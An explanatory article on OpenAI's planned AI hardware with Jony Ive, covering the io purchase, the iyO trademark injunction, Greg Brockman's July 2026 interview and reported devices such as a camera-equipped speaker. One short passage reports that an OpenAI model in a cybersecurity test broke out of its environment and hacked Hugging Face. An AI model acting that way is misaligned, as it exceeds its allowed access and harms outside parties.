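# OpenAI's family of AI devices

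## How OpenAI came to build hardware with Jony Ive

In an interview published in late July 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company is building "a family of devices" for its AI models, but he did not describe any of them. By late November 2026, OpenAI had not shown any of the devices publicly, and most published details about the first one came from anonymous sources.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its chief executive is Sam Altman, one of its founders, and its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The company has no track record in hardware, but Jony Ive has one of the longest in the industry. Born in London, he moved to California in 1992 to join Apple and led the design of the iMac, iPod, iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, according to the biography in Emerson Collective's *Sam Altman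 & Jony Ive* (2025). He left Apple in 2019 and founded LoveFrom, an independent design firm, with his friend and fellow designer Marc Newson.

Some information about the project deserves more trust than the rest. A statement is on the record when OpenAI or one of its named people has made it openly, whether in a letter, on a stage or in a court filing. Other claims come from journalists whose sources are unnamed. One example is Bloomberg's July 2026 description of a home speaker with a camera and parts that move by themselves, which Constantin (2026) repeated in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. Some early reports of this kind about the project were accurate, but nobody outside can check who is talking or why.

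The remaining grade is the allegation in court, which gives only one side's case. Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* that Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that OpenAI's hardware business relies on stolen trade secrets. OpenAI answered that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". A judge's findings carry more weight than a complaint, though early findings are provisional. The fullest account of the partnership, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026), contains all three grades. It quotes Altman from a public stage, cites an unnamed source who said the design of the first device is final, and summarises Apple's accusations.

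### From rumour to letter

The first reports of the project relied on unnamed sources. In September 2023 Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the conversations, reported that Altman and Ive had met to discuss an AI device. That December another Fortune (2023) article reported that Tang Tan, an executive leaving Apple, would join LoveFrom to work on the devices while Altman supplied the software. Both reports held up reasonably well, as Altman and Ive later dated the start of their collaboration to 2023 and Tan became a founder of the company they set up for it.

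Ive publicly confirmed that he was working with OpenAI a year later, in Tripp Mickle's New York Times profile *After Apple, Jony Ive Is Building an Empire of His Own*, published on 21 September 2024. Siegler's *An AI Device with LoveFrom OpenAI* examined the profile for news about the device. *Sam Altman and Apple's legendary designer Jony Ive are collaborating* (Morris, 2024) recounted that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and a LoveFrom client, had introduced Ive and Altman over dinner in 2023. The two discussed what generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, might do for a computer. According to a summary of the profile by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, they thought such software could sort and summarise a person's messages, identify a plant in front of them and eventually book their travel, so a machine built around it need not work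 like existing ones. The stated aim was a product "less socially disruptive than the iPhone".

About ten people worked on the project, in San Francisco offices they had occupied since February 2024. Ive had invested his own money, and Emerson Collective, the investment and philanthropic company of Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, had also invested. Mickle wrote that the venture might raise up to $1 billion by the end of the year, but Newson told him that the partners were still working out what the product would be and when it would come out.

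The team became a company called io Products. *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025), dated 21 May 2025, explains that the two men's ambitions "demanded an entirely new company", which Ive had founded about a year earlier with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive's AI Device Startup for $6.4B* puts the founding in the spring of 2024, so the first hires seem to have come slightly before the company. Unlike LoveFrom, which designs things, io was to do the engineering and product development.

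### What OpenAI paid

In the last quarter of 2024, OpenAI signed an exclusive partnership with io that gave it 23 percent of the company. On 21 May 2025, it announced that it would buy the rest. The usual figure for the deal is $6.5 billion, but Axios' *OpenAI's big hardware bet* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to pay $5 billion, in its own stock, for the parts of io it did not already own. That is almost exactly 77 percent of $6.5 billion, so the larger figure is what the deal valued all of io at.

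The io deal was still OpenAI's biggest acquisition to that date, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI forges deal with iPhone designer Jony Ive to make AI-enabled devices* (2025). At that point io had 55 people and nothing on sale. OpenAI was paying roughly $90 million of stock per employee, for the team and for designs that outsiders had not seen.

Altman and Ive announced the purchase in a video filmed around a café in San Francisco's North Beach. Ive argued that people reach today's AI through computers and phones whose basic form is decades old, and that somebody ought to try something newer. Altman said, according to Fortune (2025), that Ive had recently given him a prototype to take home and that he had been living with it. Altman also spoke of creating "a family of devices", more than a year before Brockman used the same phrase in July 2026. Ive spoke of "a family of products" in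 October 2025.

The merger was complete by 9 July 2025, when Altman and Ive added an update to their letter. The plan in May had been for io to become OpenAI's devices division under Peter Welinder, who would report to Altman. OpenAI had restarted a small hardware and robotics effort in late 2024 under Caitlin Kalinowski, a former Meta executive, and the reorganisation put her under Welinder too.

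### Who does what

Forlini and Herrera explain that Ive leads the device project but is not an OpenAI employee, though news stories often describe him as working there. He still runs LoveFrom, which supplies the design services and sets the look of the whole family of devices. The former io staff are full-time OpenAI employees and form its hardware group, which had grown from 55 people to more than 400 by July 2026. The group works in io's original building in San Francisco's Jackson Square, while OpenAI's leadership and most of its staff are across the city in Mission Bay. Altman and Ive go back and forth between the two.

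(Another "more than 400" is in circulation: Apple claims in its lawsuit that over 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. That is a count of ex-Apple people across the company, made by an opponent in court, and has nothing to do with the size of the hardware group.)

The senior people nonetheless come largely from Apple. Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, was a vice president of product design there and helped design the iPhone, Apple Watch and iPod. Hankey succeeded Ive as Apple's head of design and later rejoined him at io. Cannon, the other co-founder, also worked at Apple and had earlier helped found the email app Mailbox.

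In theory, the split lets OpenAI draw on strong people in both mechanical engineering and industrial design, and lets Ive work the way he is used to. A former colleague of Ive's at both Apple and LoveFrom told Forlini and Herrera that he pushed Apple's design studio further than many thought necessary, that the products were better for it, and that he protected the designers from internal pressure over cost and deadlines. The reporters also see risks in having several organisations shape one product, because visions and working cultures may clash and everything may take longer. Another worry is that Altman may be distracted as OpenAI prepares for a stock market listing and competes fiercely with other AI developers.

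The comparison with Apple looks weakest on protecting designers from cost and deadlines. Apple had years of experience manufacturing difficult designs in huge numbers, while OpenAI has to build a manufacturing system from scratch. At some point somebody will have to tell the designers that a part is too expensive or too slow to make, and it is not obvious who would do that when the chief designer belongs to another firm.

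LoveFrom's record is of limited help in judging the odds. The firm has 50 to 60 employees in San Francisco, including sculptors who build physical models, and it deliberately works slowly. For Ferrari's first fully electric car, the Luce, it spent months on research and produced four thick books on subjects such as speed before it designed anything. The car drew mixed reviews when Ferrari unveiled it in May 2026. Two years earlier, Morris said that LoveFrom's output since 2019 included a typeface and a new kind of coat button but no significant hardware, which puzzled some people given who ran it. Ive worked on the iPhone while he was at Apple and had its resources behind him.

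### The calm device

Altman and Ive gave their most detailed account of how their hardware should feel in a joint interview at Emerson Collective's Demo Day in San Francisco. Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025) dates the interview to Thursday, 20 November 2025, and the release of the recording to 24 November. The interviewer, Powell Jobs, had a financial interest in their work. According to heise's *Ive and Altman*, she had invested in both LoveFrom and io and, after the purchase, probably held a good deal of OpenAI stock.

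Altman said that using phones and their apps was like walking through Times Square in New York, with lights flashing in his face and one small indignity after another. He said the new device should feel like sitting in a beautiful cabin by a lake in the mountains. Fortune also reported that the device is supposed to gather information about the user's situation and habits, and use it to decide what to hold back and when to ask for the user's input. Altman spoke of "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" and said that users would come to trust the device over time.

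The calm therefore depends on the device having a lot of information about the user's situation. A phone interrupts dinner partly because it can't identify which messages matter at that moment. A device that could do so would need to detect that the user is at dinner, who else is at the table and who is writing. It would also have to be right most of the time, because hiding an urgent message is worse than not filtering messages at all. Neither man explained how the device would collect this information or where OpenAI would store it.

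Ive talked more about the object. He said he loves solutions that "teeter on appearing almost naive in their simplicity", and, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Hints at Upcoming OpenAI Device*, he wants something people reach out to touch without feeling intimidated and use "almost carelessly". Altman hoped that buyers would look at the finished product and say "That's it?" MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Sam Altman Discuss AI Device That's Playful* (2025) listed these descriptions, which could fit many kinds of device. heise observed that a listener could not tell from the interview whether the device was a wearable, something to carry or something closer to a desktop machine.

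A month earlier, at OpenAI's DevDay conference for software developers, Ive had explained his reasons for the project. He called it "the most obscene understatement" to say that people have an uncomfortable relationship with their technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship*). He hoped the new devices would ease some of the problems phones and tablets have brought, such as anxiety and poor concentration, and he did not want another "deeply serious exclusive thing". He said the team had 15 to 20 compelling product ideas and found it hard to choose among them.

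Ive may partly be trying to make amends for the iPhone. Clive Grinyer, a friend since they worked together at a London design firm before Ive joined Apple, told Forlini and Herrera that Ive feels some responsibility for what the iPhone led to. The aim has at least been consistent, from "less socially disruptive" in 2024 to the lakeside cabin comparison in 2025. But these are the intentions of two people with a product to sell, and there will be no evidence that the device calms anyone until somebody outside the company can use it.

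### The dispute over the name

The hardware was supposed to have a name. OpenAI lost the use of it within a month of announcing the purchase.

On 9 June 2025 a small company called iyO, pronounced like "io", sued io Products, OpenAI, Altman and Ive for trademark infringement. iyO makes the iyO One, a $999 device custom-fitted to the wearer's ears that lets people talk to software without a screen. The company calls it an audio computer. Eleven days after the suit was filed, Judge Trina Thompson of the federal court in San Francisco issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban meant to prevent harm while the court considers the case. OpenAI took down its io branding. Altman called the suit "silly", as Fortune (2025) reported, and wrote on X that iyO's chief executive, Jason Rugolo, had persistently tried to get OpenAI to buy or invest in his company. A lawyer who spoke to Fortune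 thought iyO's case looked strong.

iyO's theory is known as reverse confusion. In an ordinary trademark case a newcomer trades on an established name. Here the newcomer is so much more famous that customers of the older, smaller firm start to think they are dealing with the big one. iyO said the announcement had hurt its efforts to raise money, and its investors backed that up in statements to the court.

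OpenAI appealed, arguing that there was nothing to rule on yet because io had neither released nor advertised a product and would not for at least a year. Three appeal judges disagreed in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025), issued on 3 December. They wrote that the May video was "specifically designed to generate anticipation" for a first product, and noted that a working prototype existed and that io had called its own product "competitive" with iyO's in correspondence. But they read the ban as covering only products sufficiently similar to iyO's audio computer, which left OpenAI free to use "io" on something unrelated. In September, Judge Thompson had already denied iyO's request to punish OpenAI for breaching the order, according to Law360's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc. et al* (2025).

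In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had decided not to use "io" for its products and asked to postpone the next hearing until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). OpenAI had said it might launch hardware about a month after that date. At the hearing in April, Judge Thompson called it a "red flag" that the company's promise not to use the name seemed to expire just before the possible launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

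On 23 April 2026 Judge Thompson granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains OpenAI while the suit lasts. She explained her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A party that stops doing something only after being sued must make it "absolutely clear" that it will not start again, and she held that OpenAI had not. iyO had found that an entity called Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar names, covering computer hardware. When iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, OpenAI objected and did not say whether it was connected to the entity. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers announced that Weynorth's applications had been abandoned four days earlier. The judge declined to consider this because it came too late under the court's rules.

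iyO had also brought a consumer survey, in which 62.3 percent of respondents confused the two names. The net figure, after subtracting the result for a control group, was 24 percent, which implies that well over a third of the control group were confused as well. iyO argued that 15 percent is enough. OpenAI called the survey irrelevant and full of errors of method. On one point OpenAI gained ground: it showed that iyO aims at audiophiles and early adopters willing to book an ear cleaning before their fitting, who might take more care than most over what they are buying, and the judge counted that factor for neither side.

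To show that its goods differ from iyO's, OpenAI told the court that its first hardware product "will not be an in-ear device". That is more than either Altman or Ive revealed on stage.

The injunction is not a final judgment. Judge Thompson found that iyO is likely to win on its trademark claim, and the suit was still open when she ruled. iyO had expanded it in March 2026, adding Tan as a defendant and accusing him and the others of taking trade secrets. According to iyO's account in MacTech (2026), Tan preordered an iyO One in May 2024, then arranged a dinner with Dan Sargent, iyO's head of design and manufacturing, who had downloaded 33 secret files in the days before the dinner. iyO also says Sargent has admitted bringing prototypes to show Tan. Ordering a rival's product and having dinner with one of its engineers is not unusual in the industry, but the downloads would be more serious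 if iyO can prove that their contents reached io and shaped its work. iyO wants damages and a claim on whatever part of io's $6.5 billion value came from iyO's ideas or name.

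## What Greg Brockman said in July 2026

Three months after the injunction, Greg Brockman answered questions about the hardware in a video interview with Joanna Stern, a technology journalist who spent 12 years at the Wall Street Journal before founding her own outlet, New Things. She published it on YouTube on 29 July 2026 as "OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers". The video lasts more than 21 minutes, but according to the chapter times in Video Highlight's *OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers*, it covers the devices only from 6:32 to 8:08 and Apple's lawsuit for another 55 seconds. Most of what news sites reported about OpenAI's hardware the next day came from those two and a half minutes.

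### The exchange about devices

According to 智东西's lightly edited Chinese transcript, *OpenAI总裁放出狠话：ChatGPT桌面端要消灭标签页* (2026), Stern said that talking to ChatGPT seemed to call for a new kind of device, and Brockman agreed. When she asked what it would be like, he passed the question to the ChatGPT voice assistant she had brought into the conversation. ChatGPT suggested an easy-to-use, "ambient" device that would stay in the background, rely mainly but not only on voice, and make its privacy status clear. Brockman said that sounded reasonable.

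The only description of a device in the exchange came from ChatGPT, and there is no reason to think it knows OpenAI's product plans. Video Highlight's machine-written summary says the discussion of new designs "suggests an ambient computing environment", without mentioning that the suggestion was ChatGPT's.

Stern then asked about the reports of a smart speaker. "We're building a family of devices," Brockman replied, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI confirms to launch ChatGPT devices* (2026). According to the transcript, he added that neither OpenAI's investments nor its thinking about "first-party silicon" (chips that a company designs for itself) centred on any single device. He was not ready to give details. When Stern asked whether the first device needed a screen, he again tried to hand the question to ChatGPT. Stern switched her assistant off, and he then said that the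 answer remained to be seen.

Brockman's remark about chips may be the most informative thing he said on the subject, but The News International, Android Authority and The Next Web all left it out. Designing a chip is slow and expensive, and the cost is much easier to justify for several products than for one. However, Brockman only described how OpenAI was thinking about chips, so his remark doesn't establish that the first device will contain a chip designed by OpenAI.

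Finally, Stern asked whether the devices would come out in 2026, and Brockman said that people should expect them soon. He confirmed that OpenAI is working on more than one device, but he did not confirm the speaker or give a date. The Verge's *OpenAI president says it’s ‘building a family of devices’* adds that he did not confirm older rumours of a wearable either.

Brockman said little about Apple's lawsuit because the case was under way. He told Stern that OpenAI was sticking to its long-term plans, repeated the company's statement that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and added, "We are plenty innovative." The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026) inferred that OpenAI would fight the case instead of settling quietly, though Brockman did not discuss a settlement. The News International wrongly reported that Ive, who is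 OpenAI's partner, was suing OpenAI, when the company suing is Apple.

### How new the confirmation was

OpenAI had made its hardware ambitions public 14 months before the interview, which The Next Web also credited with putting those "long-rumoured" ambitions "on the record". Altman used the words "family of devices" in the video that announced the purchase of io in May 2025, and *OpenAI’s Ambitions Just Became Crystal Clear* quoted them the same day. BGR's *OpenAI And iPhone Designer Jony Ive Have Officially Teamed Up* used a close variant, "family of AI products". According to other early reports, Altman told OpenAI's staff about several devices.

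On 18 December 2025, Alex Kantrowitz of the publication Big Technology asked Sam Altman about a rumoured phone-sized device with no screen. Altman again said that OpenAI was making a family of devices, according to The Star's *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI’s upcoming devices* (2025). Two months later, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was working on a speaker and a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

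Some coverage over that period made the plan sound more definite than it was. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article described Ive's 15 to 20 product ideas as "up to 20 different OpenAI gadgets", although ideas a design team is still considering may never become products.

By July 2026 OpenAI had lost the io name and Apple had just sued it, which might have led it to cut its plans back to one product. Brockman's answer did indicate that it had not. OpenAI has kept to the wording since, referring to a "new family of devices" in an October 2026 court filing. A statement to a court deserves somewhat more weight than a remark on YouTube, since a company can face penalties for misleading a judge. Still, the phrase commits OpenAI to very little, because two products released years apart would satisfy it.

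### Where "2026" and "Jarvis" came from

One of two further claims that circulated with the story was that the first gadgets would arrive in 2026. Only Stern mentioned that year in the interview. The Verge quotes Brockman's reply as "you can expect them soon", while The News International has "You should expect them soon", which matches the Chinese transcript.

The date was much older than the interview. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive's hardware startup IO for $6.5B* (2025), a summary written when OpenAI announced the deal, already gave 2026 as the launch year for the devices. A better source is Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who said earlier in 2026 that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year (Gangwar, *Not just one*, 2026).

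Lehane was talking about unveiling a product, which can happen months before it goes on sale. His statement is therefore compatible with The Information's report that the speaker would come out in early 2027, and with what OpenAI told the court in the iyO case. A reader who missed the distinction could easily take "unveiled in 2026" and "soon" to mean a 2026 release. *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026) still described the device as a future product on 26 November 2026, which left little of the year even for the unveiling.

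The other claim was that OpenAI plans an assistant like Jarvis, the software butler that runs Tony Stark's house and armour in the *Iron Man* films. It came from Brockman's remarks to reporters on 23 July, not from the Stern interview, whose video appeared six days later. OpenAI had brought its newest voice technology to the ChatGPT desktop app that day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (2026). According to IT之家's *OpenAI将打造“贾维斯”式语音助手，未来有望登陆第三方智能眼镜* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by CNET, OpenAI raised the more distant goal of a Jarvis-like assistant and Brockman said the company was preparing to move in that direction.

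Brockman doesn't use the name "Jarvis" in any of the remarks IT之家 quotes, so the comparison may have been his, a colleague's or the reporter's. 0dev's *OpenAI Plans "Jarvis-Like" Voice Assistant for Computers and Smart Glasses* presents the assistant as a plan that Brockman revealed. "Direction" would be a fairer word than "plan", since neither account names a product or a date.

Brockman was a little more forthcoming about hardware at that briefing than he was with Stern. He said OpenAI's devices might not follow the approach of existing wearables, and that they addressed a problem that others had long neglected and OpenAI cared about a great deal. He did not say what the problem was.

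### Talking instead of typing

Brockman's main prediction to Stern was that people will come to speak to their computers for the "vast majority" of tasks, a phrase that appears in Fast Feed's copy of The Verge's story. He argued that people have always had to adapt to machines, even injuring their wrists at keyboards, and that speech lets the machine adapt to them. He also said speaking is roughly four times as fast as typing. As a sign of demand, he mentioned the "beak", a mask some office workers wear to talk to a computer without disturbing their colleagues. He doesn't use one, and he said he still prefers to type short messages.

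He had gone further at a media roundtable on 23 July, saying that clicking and typing was only "a phase" and that in a couple of years nobody would want to do it. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman* (Forlini, 2026), which quotes him, agrees that staring at small screens is tedious but doubts that voice can fully replace the keyboard. Detailed editing, code review and research seem very hard to do by voice alone, and writing things down can help a person think. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has fitted four desks with microphones for dictation, told Forlini that its investors sometimes feel awkward using them in an open-plan office.

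The beak is evidence for both sides. People would not wear something so odd unless they wanted to dictate, but they need it only because talking aloud at work is a nuisance. It is less of a nuisance at home, so the home is a sensible place for a voice company to start. The speed argument covers only what the user tells the machine. Most people read faster than they can listen, so users of a device without a screen may save time by speaking but lose some of it listening to the answers.

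In his own demonstration, Brockman asked ChatGPT, which had access to an inbox of travel emails, to check his coming trips for clashes. It found a trip to Toronto, with recording sessions, team meetings and a dinner, and described it aloud. Then it built a small web page showing the itinerary and opened it in his browser. Voice worked well for the request, but the answer was clearest on the page, which is relevant to the question about screens that he had avoided.

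Stern had told her own ChatGPT to listen throughout the conversation, interrupt whenever Brockman slipped into marketing language, and otherwise keep quiet. She said afterwards that it had mostly failed. One improvised stunt proves little about the technology, and people also find it hard to judge what counts as marketing. But Altman has promised that the calm device will have a similar ability to judge when to speak up, and here the assistant had only one instruction and one conversation to follow.

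Stern also asked why the new voice says "um" and "uh-huh" and seems to breathe. Brockman compared these sounds to the small signals people give each other while listening. He said that without them, a speaker feels as if they are talking into a void and loses track of what they were saying. He added that AI is a different kind of thing from a person and that it should free up time for people to spend with each other.

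OpenAI had recently merged the ChatGPT app with Codex, its programming tool, and many users could no longer find their old chats. "It's kind of a mess. We agree," Brockman said, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’*. He expected the separate tab for work tasks to disappear by the end of the year, and he defended the awkward interim stage by saying that OpenAI needs to release things, collect feedback and improve them. This approach is reasonable for an app but suits hardware less well, because OpenAI can't move a speaker's microphones after selling it, even though it can update the software.

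He also told Stern that the work is moving from people's computers to the cloud, so a laptop "or other device" simply connects to it, and closing the lid no longer stops the job. A home device built this way could be fairly simple, since the heavy computing would happen elsewhere. But it would be of little use without a connection, and it would have to send much of what it picked up to OpenAI's servers.

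### What he said about trust

In her description of the video, Stern asks whether any of the rest matters if OpenAI cannot earn and keep its users' trust. She spent several minutes on trust near the end of the video, after a 36-second chapter on a possible share offering, which Brockman said was not a priority. Gangwar and The Next Web did not report the trust discussion, and The News International gave it two sentences.

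Stern raised a case from earlier in July, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. According to 智东西, Brockman said that the models had been taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment and had found a flaw in another company's software. He said that the incident had led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. But the environment was not very isolated if a model inside it could break into an outside company.

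She also pressed him on the privacy of ChatGPT's temporary chats, which work much like a browser's incognito mode. Brockman accepted that OpenAI has to keep earning trust. He said the company was developing a cryptographic system that would let outsiders verify that only the AI, and no human employee, looks at a user's private data. He said more information would come within weeks.

If OpenAI delivers this, it would address one real fear about a microphone in the living room, that a stranger at the company might listen. It would not limit how much a device records or what the AI does with the recordings. Brockman offered the guarantee for ChatGPT's data and did not extend it to the devices.

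## The home speaker and the other reported products

Bloomberg described an OpenAI smart speaker in some detail on 14 July 2026, two weeks before Stern asked Brockman about one, citing people familiar with the matter. A second article on 6 August gave the speaker's shape and price. Most coverage on other websites repeats these two articles, so it adds little evidence. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the July article.

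### What Bloomberg described

Bloomberg called the product a "mobile, screen-free smart speaker", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026). A smart speaker is a voice-operated loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. This one has a rechargeable battery and can also stay plugged in. Bloomberg suggested that an owner might carry it to the laundry room during chores, to the kitchen for help with cooking and to a bedroom to play music.

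The August article added that the speaker looks like a doughnut and is roughly the size of a hockey puck, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's first AI smart speaker reportedly won't just talk, it'll move too* (2026). A standard puck is 7.6 centimetres across and 2.5 centimetres thick. The body uses high-quality metal, and the price is between $300 and $400, more than most smart speakers cost. OpenAI has not released a picture of the device. The doughnut in Android Authority's article is a concept image that ChatGPT generated.

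Bloomberg's sources said the speaker would control appliances, play media, respond to messages and answer questions through ChatGPT. Smart speakers already do most of that. This one would differ in its camera, more advanced AI models, moving parts and use of personal information such as emails, which would let it adapt to its owner and sometimes act without being asked.

OpenAI staff reportedly describe the product internally as a computer built for AI that makes busy people more productive. Bloomberg also described it as humanlike and companionable. These aims are hard to combine because a busy person wants a tool that finishes quickly and goes quiet, while a companion gives people reasons to keep talking. OpenAI will have to choose between them in many small decisions, such as how often the speaker starts a conversation.

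### What each part is for

The microphones pick up speech, and a loudspeaker behind grilles plays the answer. Lights come on when the device is listening. Because it has no screen, people in the room have few other ways to tell that the microphones are active.

The camera and other sensors are meant to give the AI information about the user's surroundings. The Information reported the camera five months before Bloomberg did. According to Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026), the camera would take in information about users as well as the space around them. A camera lets people ask about an object without describing it. It could also help the speaker judge whether anyone is in the room, though neither outlet is known to have reported that use. The other sensors remain unidentified. A camera in the home also carries privacy risks.

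Bloomberg wrote in July that the speaker's moving parts give users "a sense that it is alive". In August it reported that the parts move to show when the speaker is responding, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez cited ElliQ, a device for older adults that Intuition Robotics released in 2022, as a precedent. It looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and speaks up several times a day with a joke or a question.

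All of this has to fit into something the size of a puck with a hole in it. Motors take up space the battery needs, use its power, and make noise close to the microphones. A loudspeaker that small can't move much air, so the bass will probably be weak. Someone who wants a speaker mainly for music might get better sound for less money from another speaker.

### One request in the kitchen

OpenAI has not demonstrated the speaker in public. The following example combines the reported parts with the way existing voice assistants work.

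Suppose a woman making soup finds she has no cream. She has already carried the speaker into the kitchen, so she holds up a tub of yoghurt and asks whether she can use that instead. The microphones turn her voice into a digital signal. Software then has to work out that she is talking to the device and not to her son at the table before the lights come on. Most smart speakers wait for a fixed word such as "Alexa", but it is unclear from Bloomberg's account, as other outlets relay it, whether OpenAI's will.

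Sound alone cannot show what "that" refers to in her question, so the camera supplies a picture of the tub. If the speaker works like ChatGPT on a phone, it sends the sound and the picture over the home's Wi-Fi to OpenAI's servers, where a model identifies the yoghurt. The model may also find the recipe in her email, if she has given it access. It composes an answer saying that yoghurt will do, but that she should stir it in off the heat so it doesn't curdle. The servers send the answer back as speech, which the speaker plays while its parts move.

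If she then asks it to turn off the extractor fan, the model has to produce a command for the fan as well as a spoken reply. A mistake at this point affects what happens in the room, which is one reason the quality of the voice software matters so much.

If the doughnut lies flat, its camera will be barely above the worktop, and a saucepan could block its view of the tub. The speaker may also mistake a remark to the child for a request. If she wants the whole recipe, she would probably end up looking at her phone, because listening to twelve ingredients is slower than glancing at them. Brockman's spoken travel itinerary had the same problem.

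### The other reported products

According to 9to5Mac, Bloomberg described the speaker as one of roughly five products in development. The coverage doesn't identify all five, and outlets have together named more than five products. Some may be abandoned ideas, and others may be the same product under two names.

The lamp and the glasses have been reported in the most detail. In February 2026 The Information wrote that OpenAI was possibly working on both, and Reuters relayed its estimate that the glasses would probably not be ready for mass production until 2028. According to The Verge's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI's First ChatGPT Gadget Could Be a Smart Speaker With a Camera* (2026), OpenAI had made prototypes of gadgets such as the lamp, but The Information thought it "unclear" whether they would go on sale. Companies routinely build prototypes they never sell, so a prototype lamp is weak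 evidence that OpenAI will sell one.

In September 2025, The Information reported on a wearable pin and a digital voice recorder. Both appear in brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI reportedly developing smart speaker, glasses, voice recorder, and pin* (2025), which summarizes an article in The Verge, so its details are third-hand. Bloomberg said in July 2026 only that OpenAI had "explored" wearables, including a pendant. The pin and the pendant could easily be the same project, since both are worn near the collar and neither account describes the device in detail.

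The evidence for a pen is weaker. Around the start of 2026, eWeek's *Rumor* mentioned claims of a pen-like tool that would combine voice, handwriting and ChatGPT, and stressed that OpenAI had not confirmed them. Reports of earbuds codenamed Sweetpea also appeared in January. OpenAI has told the court in the iyO case that its first device is neither a wearable nor an in-ear product, which rules out earbuds as the first release but not as a later one.

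The most ambitious item is a replacement for the phone. According to Forlini and Herrera, industry analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported earlier in 2026 that OpenAI might be considering a smartphone in which AI agents replace apps. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Bloomberg separately listed "a mobile AI device capable of replacing the smartphone" among OpenAI's longer-term plans. Both reports describe an ambition to replace today's phones, but Bloomberg's phrase could describe a device that doesn't look like a phone. Bloomberg also wrote that OpenAI had "shown interest" in home robots, which is far short of having a product.

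OpenAI has already sold one piece of hardware, the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for programmers who use its coding software. The company made it with Work Louder, a small keyboard manufacturer. Constantin wrote that it reached customers the day after Bloomberg's first article. The keypad did not come out of io, so it reveals little about the family of devices.

### Where the accounts of the first device conflict

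Early descriptions of the first device don't sound like a home speaker. The September 2025 summary called it "pocket-size", and the Financial Times reported that it might be palm-sized with no screen, according to Fortune (2025). The dimensions Bloomberg later published reduce the apparent conflict, because a speaker the size of a hockey puck fits in a palm and in most coat pockets.

Other descriptions are harder to reconcile. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI’s Future AI Device May Be About the Size of an iPod* (2026) cites The Information and Taiwan's Economic Daily News in describing a device as small as the iPod Shuffle, Apple's clip-on music player. Neither that device nor a pen matches the reported doughnut shape. The sources may have seen different prototypes, OpenAI may have changed which product it plans to release first, or some of the sources may have been wrong.

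The reported price has also risen. In February The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the speaker, expected it to cost between $200 and $300. Bloomberg's range in August started at $300. The later figure deserves more weight because OpenAI had settled the design by then, according to the source who spoke to Forlini and Herrera. But companies often set a price shortly before launch, and OpenAI has not announced one.

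A screenless speaker with a camera is still the best-supported of the reported products, because The Information and Bloomberg both reported it, months apart. OpenAI has confirmed that at least one product has reached an advanced stage. In an October 2026 court filing, it accused a former employee of taking manufacturing data and detailed images of an unreleased product, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Showed Its Device Plans to Apple* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the product, but it could hardly make the accusation without having such files.

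### Unveiling and shipping dates

People mistook the date of Lehane's promised unveiling, and at least one other date, for a release date. A product can go on sale long after it is unveiled. Apple showed the first Apple Watch in September 2014, for example, and began selling it the following April.

io's promotional video of May 2025 said that Altman and Ive looked forward to sharing their work "next year", as Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) recalled. That was a promise to show something. In November 2025 the two men confirmed that they had a working prototype, and Ive indicated that a launch within two years was possible, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI’s First Hardware Device Emerges*. Two months later, Lehane spoke about the timing at Davos. The first court date followed in February, in a filing that MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027*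 (2026) covered. After Apple sued in July, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had kept its timetable, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*.

| Date | Who gave the timing | Unveiling | Shipping to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | io's video, on the record (Axios) | 2026 | No date |
| November 2025 | Altman and Ive, on the record (ChannelNews) | No date | Ive: launch possible within two years |
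| 19 January 2026 | Lehane, on the record (Axios) | "On track" for the second half of 2026 | No date |
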